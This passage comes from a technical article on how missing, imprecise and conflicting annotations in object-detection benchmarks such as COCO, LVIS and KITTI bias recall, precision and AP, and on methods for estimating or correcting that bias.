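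Recall suits this approach because its formula doesn't include false positives. *Losing the name before the box* (2026) traces this use of recall from average recall for object proposals, which Hosang and colleagues introduced in a 2016 study, to today's scores for finding objects of unfamiliar classes.

But leaving out false positives fixes only the problem with precision, because measured recall still depends on which objects have labels. Accepting only objects on which several annotators agree inflates recall further. If two annotators must both box an object independently, the chance of a label falls from 0.95 to 0.90 for the easy objects in the example and from 0.4 to 0.16 for the hard ones, and measured recall rises from 80.8% to 85.8%. If a box from either annotator is enough, measured recall falls from 80.8% to 77.1%, which is closer to the true 72%.

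Recall used alone also needs a safeguard against detectors that cover the image in boxes. Liu and colleagues require outlines that don't overlap, so each pixel can belong to only one object. Most other evaluators limit the number of boxes per image, as in average recall. Under such a limit, a correct box around an unlabelled object can lower measured recall, because it takes the place of a box that could have matched a labelled object.

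### Detectors that posed as a proposal method

Chavali and colleagues showed how misleading recall on incomplete labels can be for object proposal methods. These methods return boxes that might contain an object of any kind, without naming the object. Nearly all the best entries in the 2014 ImageNet detection contest used one to decide which parts of an image to classify. Other uses, such as discovering classes that nobody has labelled yet, need proposals for every kind of object.

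Researchers usually tested these methods on PASCAL VOC by measuring recall for a given number of boxes. VOC has labels for only 20 classes, so a method gets no credit for finding the plates, glasses and lamps in a dining room and can reach 100% recall by finding only the table and chairs.

To exploit this, Chavali and colleagues trained ordinary detectors for VOC's 20 classes, pooled their most confident boxes and presented them as proposals. They called this method DMP, for "Detector Masquerading as Proposal generator". It beat every real proposal method they compared it with. With 10 boxes per image, it scored 0.55 on a summary of recall over different IoU thresholds. EdgeBoxes, a general method, needed 50 boxes to match that.

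A set of 20 class detectors is not a general way of finding objects. In the formula, a is close to 1 for the listed classes and 0 for all others, and the disguised detectors' d follows the same pattern. Suppose half of the objects belong to listed classes. A method that finds 80% of those and 10% of the rest has a true recall of 45% but a measured recall of 80%. A method that finds 60% of all objects, listed or not, has a higher true recall of 60% but a lower measured recall, also 60%.

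Chavali and colleagues then added labels to see whether this would expose the trick. They started from PASCAL Context, an earlier project that had assigned a class to every pixel in VOC's 2010 images, and hand-drew boxes around every instance of the 60 most frequent object classes beyond VOC's original 20. There were about as many new boxes as old ones, so roughly half of the objects in the 80 classes had previously had no label.

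Every method did worse on the 60 new classes than on the original 20, perhaps because the new objects tend to be smaller. The disguised detectors dropped the most. Even with twice as many labelled objects, however, they still scored slightly higher than the general methods across all 80 classes, because the original classes supplied about half of the labels.

Tests on other datasets gave similar results. On COCO, the disguised detectors led on VOC's 20 classes but not on the remaining ones. On NYU-Depth V2, which has 1,449 densely labelled indoor images and includes only eight of VOC's classes, they tended to do poorly, although some real proposal methods did worse.

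The researchers also devised a check that doesn't require complete labels. They trained a method on a growing number of COCO classes, from 10 to 60, with 50 examples of each, and tested it on about 500 images with labels for all 60. A general proposal method should gain little from seeing more classes, while a detector disguised as one should keep improving. R-CNN, one of the disguised detectors, improved steadily as classes were added, while Objectness, a proposal method that also learns from examples, hardly changed.

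More classes also meant more training images, which could explain some of R-CNN's improvement. Chavali and colleagues consider this unlikely, because each class added only about 40 images. Objectness was trained on the same extra images and didn't improve much, but it is a simpler method and may be less able to learn from them.

They found no sign that existing proposal methods had exploited the flaw, and most worked well on other datasets and classes. The experiment exposed a weakness in the test rather than in the published methods. That weakness mattered for the future because more and more proposal methods were learning from labelled boxes, and a detector for the labelled classes does best on such a test.

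### Recall of unknown objects

Open-world detection now has the same problem. An open-world detector must find objects from classes it had no training labels for and mark them "unknown". The main score for this is unknown recall, the share of unknown test objects that an "unknown" box matches with an IoU of at least 0.5.

*Addressing the Challenges of Open-World Object Detection* (Pershouse, Miller and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual test for open-world detectors, which divides COCO's 80 classes into four groups of 20. The detector learns one group after another, and the classes it has yet to learn serve as the unknown ones. COCO's annotators, however, knew all 80 classes and looked for them. A lamp or a shoe belongs to none of the groups, so finding one doesn't raise the detector's score.

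The best scores are still fairly low. *NEST* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports an unknown recall of 29.8% to 43.5% on nine versions of the test, compared with 13.2% to 31.9% for the strongest earlier method on each. These figures describe everyday objects that annotators noticed, so they don't show how well the detector would find a fallen tree or an object that annotators tend to overlook.

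Here too, the number of boxes needs a limit, and *Knowing the Unknown* (2026) sets it at 100 per image. NEST uses the same limit, which covers known and unknown objects together. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that part of their gain comes from giving more of the 100 boxes to unknown objects. With the same number of "unknown" boxes as each earlier method, their detector still found 1.2 to 1.6 times as many unknown objects.

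In an even simpler approach, Pershouse and colleagues took an ordinary Faster R-CNN and changed the label of every detection with a confidence below 0.2 to "unknown". This gave an unknown recall of 14% to 19%, compared with 3% to 12% for three purpose-built methods. Unknown recall doesn't measure how many of these doubtful boxes contained an object. Their own, more sophisticated detector sometimes marked legs, eyes or patches of background as objects, and those mistakes don't lower its unknown recall either.

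The limit on boxes also means that unknown recall partly measures how well a detector ranks its boxes. In one version of the test, Zhang and colleagues found that their starting detector located 61% of the unknown objects and marked them correctly, but lost them when it cut its list to 100 boxes, because patches of background had higher scores. Most of their improvement came from ranking boxes by how well each seemed to fit an object.

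### How many apparent false positives are real objects

In *Attribution Gaps in Zero-Training LLM+OVOD Pipelines*, Yen (2026) visually checked the unmatched detections of a system that isn't restricted to a list of classes. In this system, Gemma-3, a language model that accepts images, names the objects in a photograph, and the open-vocabulary detector YOLO-World then draws a box for each name.

On COCO's 5,000 validation images, the system returned 27,273 boxes. Of these, 12,139 failed to reach an IoU of 0.5 with any COCO box. They fall into three groups:

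| Unmatched detections | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap no COCO box | 3,940 | 32.5% |
| Overlap only a box of another class, such as a helmet on a person | 6,468 | 53.3% |
| Loose box on the named object | 1,731 | 14.3% |

Yen inspected 200 detections from the group that overlaps no COCO box and judged 151 (75.5%) to be real objects without a label, 32 to be wrong and 17 to be unclear. Yen knew the hypothesis and could see the name the system gave each object, so two other people then judged 100 unmatched boxes without seeing the names. These 100 boxes came from the first two groups, and Yen counted all loose boxes as invalid.

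Mixed in with the 100 boxes were 50 that certainly contained an object and 50 that Yen had moved or shrunk so that they did not properly enclose one. These controls made it possible to correct for the judges' mistakes:

corrected share = (share accepted + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of good control boxes that a judge accepts, and specificity is the share of bad ones that the judge rejects. If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.94 accepts 87% of the test boxes, the corrected estimate of the share that are good is (0.87 + 0.94 − 1) / (0.96 + 0.94 − 1) = 0.81 / 0.90, or 90%.

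After this correction, the two judges' answers imply that 77% and 66% of all 12,139 unmatched detections were valid. With only 100 test boxes, the margins of error are wide, from 68% to 85% for the first judge and from 56% to 76% for the second. Yen had also replaced one of the original judges after seeing that judge's results, because the judge kept accepting areas of sky and wall as objects, against the instructions.

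If these estimates are right, the system's true precision is about 85% to 90%, while scoring against COCO's boxes gives 55.5%. In an independent check that year, which Yen cites, Batool and colleagues looked at a detector's most confident box in each of 100 COCO images. They reported that 48% and 42% were valid objects without a label.

Most of these objects belong to classes outside COCO's list, such as gloves, hats and rubbish bins, so they don't count as missing labels in COCO. COCO-ReM, the version of COCO with added objects, has boxes for only 6.3% of the unmatched detections. LVIS, which has a much longer list of classes, has boxes for 39.6% of those in the images it covers. Of the detections whose names were in COCO's list, 80.9% matched a COCO box, compared with 31.0% of the rest. The study is therefore strong evidence against using precision on COCO to judge a detector that isn't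 restricted to COCO's classes, but weaker evidence about the precision of a detector trained on those 80 classes.

The same system found only 38.7% of the objects that COCO does label. With more complete labels, some of its boxes that had counted as wrong now counted as correct, but the labels also added many objects that it had missed. Its AP, ignoring class names, was 0.207 with COCO's labels, 0.204 with COCO-ReM's and 0.110 with LVIS's.

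Misleading false positives can also affect how developers design a system. *Decoupled Pipeline with Proposal Reranking and Score Fusion* (2026) describes an entry in a contest to detect marine species. Many of the entry's apparent false positives were real organisms that had no label or didn't belong to the contest's 32 classes. The developers avoided filtering out doubtful detections too aggressively, because trying to improve measured precision could have trained the model not to detect real animals.

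### Searching some images exhaustively

The most direct remedy is to pick some test images at random, search them as thoroughly as possible for unlabeled objects, and calculate precision and recall on those images alone. Random selection matters because choosing images that are easy to label completely would leave out the crowded scenes where both people and detectors miss the most objects.

A moderate sample, such as 1,000 objects, gives a useful estimate of recall. If recall is 72%, the margin of error is about plus or minus 3 percentage points. In practice the margin is wider, because objects in the same photograph tend to be similarly easy or hard to find.

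Even a thorough search misses some objects. Penquitt and colleagues' re-annotation missed about 6% of those in COCO. Suppose a search in the 100-object example finds every easy object and 80% of the hard ones, so it also misses 6% overall. Measured recall is then 70.2 / 94, or 74.7%. The search removes about two thirds of the original bias but leaves measured recall 2.7 points too high.

Chavali and colleagues add that "full" annotation has no clear meaning until someone decides what counts as an object. A bicycle wheel, a window in a building and an eye in a face could all count. A fixed list of classes largely settles this, but recall then applies only to those classes.

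### Checking each class in its own images

LVIS needs complete labels for a class only in that class's own subset of images, a design that Gupta and colleagues call a federated dataset. The subset has two parts:

- The positive set contains images in which annotators found the class and tried to outline every instance.
- The negative set contains images in which annotators confirmed that the class doesn't appear.

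The scoring code evaluates detections of a class only in these two sets. If a detector reports a spoon in an image in neither spoon set, the detection counts as neither right nor wrong. The detector isn't given the sets, so it has to look for every class in every image.

To build the sets, annotators first take turns adding one object of a new class to each image, until three visits add no new class. The researchers run this process twice and keep only the classes found both times. For each remaining class in each image, five annotators mark all the instances. After others have drawn and checked the outlines, up to five people judge whether any instance is still missing, and at least four must agree that none is. For the negative set, up to five people check a randomly chosen image for the class, and the image is rejected if any of them reports it.

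LVIS largely keeps missing labels from lowering measured precision by counting false positives only where people have specifically looked for the class. It does not count them in the 9% of positive cases flagged as incomplete.

It does less for recall. If the only spoon in an image is half hidden behind a plate, annotators may never list "spoon" for that image. The image then stays out of the positive set for spoons, and a detector is not penalized for missing the spoon. Requiring two separate runs to agree on a class makes such omissions more likely. The labels within a positive set may be nearly complete, but the set includes only images in which annotators noticed the class.

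Gupta and colleagues annotated 5,000 images twice to test how consistent their process was. The two results had an average F1 score of 0.87, where F1 combines precision and recall and 1 means complete agreement. But both rounds started from the same list of classes for each image, so a class missing from the list was missing from both. The test therefore measures how consistently annotators mark instances of a class they already know is there.

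When three detectors trained on COCO were scored against both COCO's and LVIS's labels for the same classes, AP differed by less than one point. This suggests that LVIS's federated design is a workable substitute for checking every class in every image. However, both sets of labels could lack the same hard objects, so the small difference doesn't show that either gives the right recall.

Precision under this design also depends on how many images without the class the organisers include, because a detector can produce false positives on each one. In a simulation on COCO, raising the number of these negative images from 50 to 5,000 per class lowered AP by about two points.

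### Estimating the unseen from two annotators

Capture-recapture is a cheaper approach that estimates how many objects the labels miss without finding them. Biologists have used it since the 1890s to count fish and birds. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2013) explains how it applies to any two people who search for the same things.

Let annotator A find N_A objects and annotator B find N_B, with N_AB objects found by both. If all objects are equally easy to find and the two work independently, then A should find the same share of B's objects as of all N objects:

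N_AB / N_B ≈ N_A / N, and therefore N ≈ N_A × N_B / N_AB

Webster and Kemp refine this for small numbers. Their estimate of how many objects both annotators missed is

missed ≈ (N_A − N_AB + 1) × (N_B − N_AB + 1) / N_AB

In a medical literature review, one reader found 177 relevant papers, another found 265, and 171 were on both lists. Applied to these counts, the formula suggests that both readers missed about four other relevant papers.

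For the 100 objects in the earlier example, each annotator finds 78.5 on average, and about 68 are found by both (70 × 0.95² + 30 × 0.4²). The simple formula gives 78.5² / 68, or about 91 objects. Together the annotators found 89, so the formula implies that they missed about 2, when they actually missed 11.

The estimate is too low because the same objects are hard for both annotators, as they were for COCO's eight workers, so the two lists overlap more than the formula assumes. Webster and Kemp warn that this happens when some groups of items are much harder to find than others, though they argue that a lower bound is better than no estimate. Their formula for the standard deviation gives about 1.6 objects here, but it accounts for chance and not for differences in difficulty, so the true total of 100 is more than five standard deviations above the estimate.

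Using the detector as the second searcher doesn't help either. If people confirm which of its boxes contain real objects, the estimated total is 78.5 × 72 / 63.45, or 89. The detector's recall would then be 72 / 89, or 80.8%, the same as its measured recall. The figures match because measured recall already relies on the capture-recapture assumption that labelled objects are as easy to find as all the others.

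The estimate improves if researchers can separate easy objects from hard ones, for instance by size or by how much of each object is hidden. In the example, the two annotators each find 66.5 easy objects, 63.2 of them in common, which gives the correct total of 70. They each find 12 hard objects, 4.8 of them in common, which gives the correct total of 30.

The same data can correct recall. Annotator A finds 40% of B's hard objects and 95% of the easy ones, so each labelled hard object should count as 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 objects and each labelled easy object as 1 / 0.95 = 1.05. With these weights, the detector finds 63 of 70 easy objects and 9 of 30 hard ones, so its measured recall equals the true 72%.

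This requires two independent searches. In the 2026 re-annotation, each annotator saw the points that earlier annotators had placed, which helps people find more objects but leaves no independent searches to compare. The method also requires a large test set, because the estimate for hard objects in the example depends on the five or so that both annotators found. If annotators never box a certain kind of object, such as pedestrians beyond a certain distance, there are no labelled examples to weight more heavily.

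## How imprecise and conflicting test boxes limit a score

Imprecise test boxes can lower an accurate detector's score, mainly on small objects and at strict IoU thresholds. For COCO's small objects, pessimistic and optimistic estimates of the same detector's AP differ by 13.5 points on average, even at the lenient threshold of 0.5. Disagreement between annotators also limits scores, but a detector can agree with an annotator more closely than a second annotator does.

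### The same slip costs small objects more

Suppose an annotator draws a box of exactly the right size but places it 2 pixels too far to the right and 2 pixels too low. The damage depends on the size of the object:

- On a 20-pixel square, the drawn box and the correct one share 18 × 18 = 324 pixels and together cover 476, so their IoU is 0.68.
- On a 200-pixel square, they share 198 × 198 = 39,204 pixels and together cover 40,796, so their IoU is 0.96.

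A detector that returns the correct box passes all ten of COCO's thresholds on the large square but only four on the small one.

Even rounding box edges to whole pixels can lower scores for small objects. COCO's boxes are drawn around object outlines, so their edges can lie at fractions of a pixel. Murrugarra-Llerena, Kirsten and Jung (2022), in *Can we trust bounding box annotations for object detection?*, moved each edge outward to the next whole pixel. They then scored the unrounded boxes against the rounded ones, treating the unrounded boxes as a perfect detector's output. AP stayed at 100 for large objects (over 96 × 96 pixels in area) but fell to 97.7 for medium ones and 82.4 for small ones (under 32 × 32). At the 0.95 threshold, the score for small objects fell to 13.6.

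Real detectors' AP on small objects changed by less than a point, probably because the edges of their predicted boxes were already off by more than the rounding. But YOLO-R P6, which led EfficientDet D7 by 0.1 points before the rounding, trailed it by 0.1 afterwards.

People's choices about where an object ends make a bigger difference. PASCAL VOC has both hand-drawn boxes and outlines for 2,913 images. Murrugarra-Llerena and colleagues fitted a tight box to each outline and compared it with the hand-drawn one. In one image, the hand-drawn box left out a cat's tail that the outline included. In another, the box included the hidden part of a bicycle, which the annotator had guessed. About 15% of the bottle pairs had an IoU below 0.5. SSD300, an older detector, lost 6.3 points at the 0.75 threshold when the researchers switched from one set of test boxes to the other. For comparison, a new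 training method for placing box edges had a reported gain of 1.6 points on VOC at the same threshold.

Some objects, such as rip currents, have no clear edge. For *RipBench* (2026), a benchmark for finding rip currents off beaches, two experts each relabelled 200 frames that the other had labelled, without seeing the first labels. They agreed on 95% to 98% of the currents at an IoU of 0.5 but on only 52% to 68% at 0.75, depending on whether they drew upright boxes, tilted boxes or outlines. The frames had already passed a check that a current was there, so these figures measure only how consistently the experts placed it.

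A fixed IoU threshold is therefore stricter for small objects than for large ones. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst (2026), in *KαLOS finds Consensus*, compared two annotators' boxes in the same LVIS image with boxes from unrelated images to find the IoU at which a match becomes more likely than chance. That IoU was about 0.51 for large objects, 0.25 for medium ones and 0.02 for small ones. A threshold of 0.5 can thus reject many pairs of boxes that two people drew around the same small object.

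### An optimistic and a pessimistic AP

Murrugarra-Llerena and Jung (2025), in *Noise-Aware Evaluation of Object Detectors*, estimate how far such imprecision could move a detector's AP. They treat d = 1 − IoU as a distance between boxes. This distance obeys the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. Let D be the detector's box, H the human box and C the unknown correct box. Then

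d(D, C) ≤ d(D, H) + d(H, C)

and, by the same rule, d(D, C) ≥ d(D, H) − d(H, C). In terms of IoU, this gives

IoU(D, H) − d(H, C) ≤ IoU(D, C) ≤ IoU(D, H) + d(H, C)

Suppose the detector's box has an IoU of 0.60 with the human box, and the human box has an IoU of 0.87 with the correct one. The detector's IoU with the correct box can then differ from 0.60 by at most 1 − 0.87 = 0.13, so it lies between 0.47 and 0.73. A detection that passes at the 0.5 threshold against the human box might therefore fail against the correct box, or might pass at 0.7 as well.

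Nobody knows d(H, C) for a particular box. Murrugarra-Llerena and Jung therefore estimate its average for each size of box:

1. They paired COCO's original boxes with the professional re-annotation of five classes by Ma and colleagues, and treated the new boxes as correct. After dropping pairs with an IoU below 0.1, they had 284,392 pairs.
2. They measured how far apart the edges were and dropped every pair in which any edge had an unusually large error. This left 165,840 pairs, with an average IoU of 0.89.
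3. They fitted a curve to the errors. Most errors were close to zero, and larger ones became rarer at a roughly exponential rate, so they chose a Laplace distribution, p(x) ∝ exp(−|x| / σ), cut off at a maximum error. A larger σ means that large errors are more common.
4. They used this curve to calculate the expected IoU between a human box and the correct one for each width and height, assuming that the four edges have independent errors.

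The calculated IoU is 0.76 for boxes with both sides under 32 pixels, 0.93 for those with both sides between 32 and 96, and 0.98 for those with both sides over 96. The measured averages are 0.80, 0.92 and 0.97.

The scoring program then adds the expected distance to each detection's IoU to get an upper AP and subtracts it to get a lower one. The results for YOLOv10 X, one of 18 detectors in the test, are typical:

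| Objects in COCO | AP50, lower | AP50, ordinary | AP50, upper | AP, lower | AP, ordinary | AP, upper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 46.3 | 55.6 | 60.0 | 21.0 | 37.1 | 51.4 |
| Medium | 76.0 | 77.9 | 79.1 | 50.6 | 59.9 | 67.5 |
| Large | 82.9 | 84.1 | 84.4 | 67.2 | 71.0 | 73.9 |

The average gap between the upper and lower AP50 across all detectors is about 1.1 points for large objects, 3.4 for medium ones and 13.5 for small ones. At the 0.95 threshold, every detector's lower score for small objects is zero, because even a detection identical to the human box has an IoU below 0.95 after the subtraction.

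Over objects of all sizes, YOLOv10 X has an AP of 54.4, with a lower AP of 44.3 and an upper AP of 63.0. Ten of the other 17 detectors have ordinary scores in that range. The ranking still has some meaning, because the upper AP is calculated as if every human error hurt the detector, and the lower AP as if every error helped it. Real errors do some of each, so the AP against perfect boxes is probably well inside the range. It could in principle lie outside, since the method uses average errors and some boxes are much worse than average.

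Rankings can still change when scores are close. On small objects, YOLOv10 S beats one version of the detector RepPoints by 0.6 points on ordinary AP but trails it by 0.6 points on upper AP.

### How well the error curve describes people

The width of these ranges depends on a curve fitted to data from only five of the 80 classes. Murrugarra-Llerena and Jung also acknowledge that the new boxes may contain errors, and that using one curve for all sizes is a simplification.

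In their earlier study of label convergence, Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst found so many pairs with an IoU of exactly 1 in the COCO re-annotation that they suspect some of the new boxes are copies of the old ones. Three datasets in which several people had labelled the same images under one set of guidelines contained no such pair. Copies make human error look smaller than it is, but the old and new COCO annotators also followed different guidelines, which makes it look larger. Dropping 42% of the pairs as outliers adds uncertainty because it removes both mismatched objects and boxes that really were bad. It isn't clear which of these effects is strongest.

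In *KαLOS finds Consensus*, Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst measured human error in the three datasets with consistent guidelines, which cover everyday photographs, chest X-rays and historical documents. Very large errors were more common than a bell curve predicts, which agrees with the choice of a Laplace curve. Two annotators' boxes were further apart on larger objects, but errors in width and height were proportionally larger on small ones. Annotators shifted boxes horizontally or vertically more often than diagonally, as one would expect if a single edge is usually much further off than the other three.

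People's box errors are larger relative to object size when the object is small, so training experiments that loosen boxes in proportion to object size give small objects too little error compared with large ones.

### Scoring one set of human labels against another

The triangle inequality applies only to imprecise box edges. Annotators also disagree about whether an object is there, what it is, and whether to box several things together. In one LVIS image of a kitchen, one annotator boxed two cupboards separately and another drew one box around both. They also disagreed about whether a drawer belonged to the cupboard above it.

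Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst tried to capture all such conflicts in one number, which they call label convergence. They used 5,000 LVIS images that have two sets of labels, and scored one set against the other:

1. Treat one set as a detector's output, and give every box a confidence of 0.99.
2. Treat the other set as the reference labels, and calculate AP over COCO's ten thresholds. Swap the roles of the two sets at random.
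3. Repeat this on 1,000 random samples of 500 images, and use the spread of the results to calculate a 95% interval.

The average AP was 65.1, with an interval of 62.6 to 67.5. Co-DETR, a strong transformer detector, scored 66.8 on the same images. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst conclude that detectors have nearly reached the limit that contradictory labels place on LVIS scores, and that better labels now matter more than better models.

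AP can compare only two sets at a time. For datasets with more annotators per image, they used Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement as kappa does but here also counts a missed object as a disagreement. They fitted a straight line to samples for which they had both numbers:

AP = 0.836 × alpha + 0.197

| Dataset | Estimated AP between annotators | Best detector |
|---|---|---|
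| LVIS, everyday photographs | 62.6 to 67.5 | 66.8 |
| VinDr-CXR, chest X-rays (IoU threshold 0.4) | 44.1 to 50.1 | 31.4 |
| TexBiG, historical documents | 80.3 to 83.5 | 49.8 |

On the X-rays and documents, the best detectors scored far below the estimated agreement between people, so conflicting labels probably weren't their main problem. These two estimates are rougher than the one for LVIS, and Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst call them less reliable than a direct calculation. The line gives an AP of 103 for perfect agreement, but AP can't exceed 100, so the true relationship can't be straight all the way.

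The documents score highest because their objects are large and have clear edges. Prokhorov and Kalinin (2026), in *Quantifying Annotation Agreement in Object Detection with Optimal Transport*, found that box placement errors rarely matter much in TexBiG. They contrast TexBiG with a set of facial photographs in which two groups of experts boxed acne. The first group drew 18,983 boxes. The second was told to mark more of the spots and drew 32,443, although it labelled fewer images. At most 59% of the second group's boxes could therefore match one from the first. Most of that gap comes from the instructions, so it doesn't show how well people can agree when they follow the same ones.

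### Why a detector can beat the annotators' agreement

A detector can exceed label convergence, which Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst describe as an upper bound on its performance, because it can agree with an annotator more closely than another person does. This can happen in at least three ways.

It can avoid the annotators' random errors. Suppose each annotator's error on an edge follows a bell curve around the correct position, with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. Random errors partly cancel during training, so a good detector can learn the correct position. It then differs from an annotator only by that annotator's own error, typically 3 pixels. Two annotators differ by both of their errors combined:

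√(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 pixels

All four edges of the detector's box are within 3 pixels of the annotator's in 22% of cases, compared with 7% for a second annotator's box. Two careful people's boxes typically have an IoU of about 0.87. If the gap between the IoU and 1 shrinks in the same proportion as the edge errors, the detector's IoU with either person is about 0.91, which passes nine of COCO's thresholds instead of eight.

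The same effect appears outside object detection. In *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) found in a large set of simulations that a model can agree with an annotator better than two annotators agree with each other, especially when the annotators are noisy. They note that an earlier study had found many real systems that do this. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) presents a proof that accuracy against several people's combined labels can serve as a lower bound on a classifier's true accuracy. This result can't be assumed to hold for detection, because detectors and annotators often make the same mistakes, which raises the measured score.

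A detector that learns the more common convention can also agree with annotators more often than they agree with each other. If 80% of annotators include a car's mirrors in the box and 20% leave them out, two random annotators follow the same convention 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. A detector that always includes the mirrors agrees with a random annotator 80% of the time. With an even split, both figures are 50%. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst acknowledge that a model could exceed their threshold by following a dominant convention, and they recommend that annotators contribute roughly equal numbers of labels.

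The third advantage is that a detector ranks its boxes, which can raise its AP. Suppose two people each box 100 objects, 80 of the boxes match, and one person's boxes are scored against the other's. The boxes are unranked, so the 20 unmatched ones are spread through the list. Precision stays near 0.8 up to the maximum recall of 0.8, and AP is about 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A detector that returns the same 100 boxes but ranks the 80 matching ones first has an AP of 0.80.

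The detector can also add doubtful boxes at the end of its list with almost no loss of AP. If it adds 200 more and 10 of them match, AP rises to about 0.84. In the LVIS kitchen, it could match either annotator by returning one box for each cupboard and another around both, while a person has to choose between the two. The 65.1 for human labels and the 66.8 for Co-DETR therefore don't measure quite the same skill.

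### What Co-DETR's score means

Co-DETR may already have exceeded the agreement between the two sets of LVIS labels. The interval of 62.6 to 67.5 describes how much the result varies between samples of 500 images. If the variation shrinks with the square root of the number of images, as it does for a simple average, the interval for all 5,000 would be only about 64.3 to 65.9, which is below Co-DETR's 66.8.

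The agreement between the two sets may be lower than 65.1 when measured on all the images at once, because AP is not a simple average and small samples can inflate it. Gupta and colleagues found in simulations that AP tends to come out too high when a class appears in few images. They also report that the median class had only nine labelled objects when they first labelled the 5,000 images, which leaves about one in a typical sample of 500.

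The figure may also be too high because both sets of labels started from the same list of classes for each image. It is not a measure of agreement between individual annotators, since several people worked on each image in each set. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst also caution that the 5,000 images may not represent the rest of LVIS.

When a detector scores above human agreement, the test can no longer reliably separate good detectors from better ones. The score also doesn't prove that the detector is better than people. *Explainable Agreement through Simulation* (2018), which studies the same problem in text classification, warns that a model scoring above human agreement may be learning noise in the dataset. For a detector, that noise could include annotators' habit of skipping small objects.

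Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst repeated their conclusion in March 2026, when they still placed current models inside the LVIS interval. Many newer models report F1 instead, which doesn't depend on a ranking. *GroundAnything* (2026) lists F1 scores on LVIS for several of them:

| Model | F1 at IoU 0.5 | F1 at IoU 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| SenseNova-Vision | 69.8 | 28.9 |
| Kimi-K3 | 65.5 | 19.3 |
| Grounding DINO | 64.3 | 24.8 |

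Gupta and colleagues' two sets of labels had an F1 of 87 against each other at an IoU of 0.5. This suggests that detectors still fall well short of human agreement when they can't benefit from ranking their boxes. The comparison is rough, because the human figure is for outlines instead of boxes and the shared list of classes raises it.

A fairer test would score people and detectors in the same way, without confidence values, against the same set of annotators. Prokhorov and Kalinin's measure could serve for this. It pairs up the boxes in two sets so that the total penalty is as low as possible. A pair's penalty grows with the distance between its boxes and is higher if their classes differ, and each unmatched box adds a fixed penalty. Two boxes that just miss an IoU threshold therefore add a smaller penalty than two that are far apart. If a detector's average penalty against each annotator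 is lower than the annotators' penalty against each other, its advantage can't come from ranking boxes by confidence, though it could still come from copying a habit the annotators share.

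## What happens to scores when test labels are corrected

Correcting a test set's labels can raise or lower detectors' scores. On COCO, more precise outlines in the labels raised the scores for predicted outlines, while labels for thousands of additional objects lowered the scores for predicted boxes. On KITTI, one set of new labels lowered one detector's AP by about two thirds and raised another's by a third, mostly because only the first detector had been trained on the old labels.

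### Two corrections of COCO with opposite results

Singh and colleagues scored fifty public detectors, all trained on COCO's original labels, against COCO-ReM, their version of the dataset with redrawn outlines and added objects. Every detector scored 2.0 to 7.7 points higher than on the original labels. Penquitt and colleagues scored six detectors against their 2026 re-annotation, and on COCO all six scored 0.1 to 5.2 points lower than on the original labels.

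The COCO-ReM scores are mask AP, which compares outlines, while the 2026 scores are box AP, which compares bounding boxes. If a detector outlines a dog of 10,000 pixels exactly, but the human outline cuts off 500 pixels of fur and includes 500 pixels of grass, the two outlines share 9,500 pixels and together cover 10,500. Their IoU is 0.90, so the detection fails at COCO's strictest threshold, 0.95. A box depends only on the outline's four extreme points, so if both outlines reach the same points, the boxes are identical.

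Singh and colleagues also scored four strong detectors at successive stages of their correction, which shows where the gain comes from:

| Test labels | Objects | Average mask AP |
|---|---|---|
| Original COCO | 36,781 | 49.6 |
| Outlines redrawn, same objects | 36,781 | 57.3 |
| Objects added from LVIS | 41,168 | 55.6 |
| Final COCO-ReM | 40,689 | 55.5 |

Redrawing the outlines raised AP by 7.7 points, and adding missing objects then lowered it by 1.7. Singh and colleagues attribute the drop to the larger test set, because AP tends to be higher on smaller test sets. A simpler explanation is that the added objects are hard to detect. COCO's workers had skipped them, and detectors trained on COCO's labels have learned to treat many similar objects as background.

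So the two studies agree about added objects. The 2026 re-annotation added 40% more boxes, compared with 11% in COCO-ReM, and better outlines could raise box AP only a little.

The scores at separate IoU thresholds fit this account. The table averages the published scores of the same four detectors on COCO-ReM and of the six in the 2026 comparison:

| IoU threshold | Outlines, original → COCO-ReM | Boxes, original → 2026 labels |
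|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73.4 → 73.0 | 64.5 → 62.4 |
| 0.75 | 54.2 → 60.0 | 51.0 → 46.7 |
| All ten | 49.6 → 55.5 | 46.9 → 43.8 |

At the lenient threshold, where precise edges hardly matter, these four detectors score no higher on COCO-ReM, and many weaker ones score slightly lower. The lowest-scoring of the fifty fell from 58.5 to 56.8. At the 0.95 threshold, however, the four detectors' average score rose from 4.3 to 14.2.

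The 2026 boxes had the opposite effect at an IoU threshold of 0.75, probably in part because an error of one or two pixels lowers IoU most for small objects. Grounding DINO's AP fell from 40.1 to 28.0 on small objects and from 61.1 to 50.3 on medium ones, but rose slightly on large ones, from 72.6 to 72.9. The other five detectors lost between 3.8 and 10.9 points on small objects, while their scores on large objects rose or fell by at most 3.3 points.

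A Faster R-CNN trained on COCO's original labels also had a lower box AP when tested on the earlier re-annotations by Ma and colleagues and by Zimmermann and colleagues.

### What each detector had trained on

The 2026 comparison covers four datasets. This table gives each detector's AP on the original labels and then on the new ones:

| Detector | COCO | Cityscapes | KITTI | PASCAL VOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
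| Grounding DINO | 56.9 → 52.1 | 34.2 → 43.8 | 29.2 → 39.4 | 80.0 → 73.8 |
| YOLO-World | 44.5 → 43.8 | 24.1 → 30.4 | 19.9 → 24.4 | 69.6 → 65.4 |
| OWL-ViT | 28.7 → 28.6 | 11.6 → 13.8 | 9.3 → 9.6 | 52.8 → 49.2 |
| RT-DETR | 52.4 → 47.2 | 38.2 → 42.5 | 78.5 → 27.3 | 70.3 → 64.2 |
| YOLOv8 | 51.7 → 47.8 | 38.1 → 44.4 | 74.7 → 26.7 | 74.4 → 67.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | 47.1 → 43.1 | 35.9 → 41.0 | 65.3 → 26.7 | 61.2 → 55.6 |

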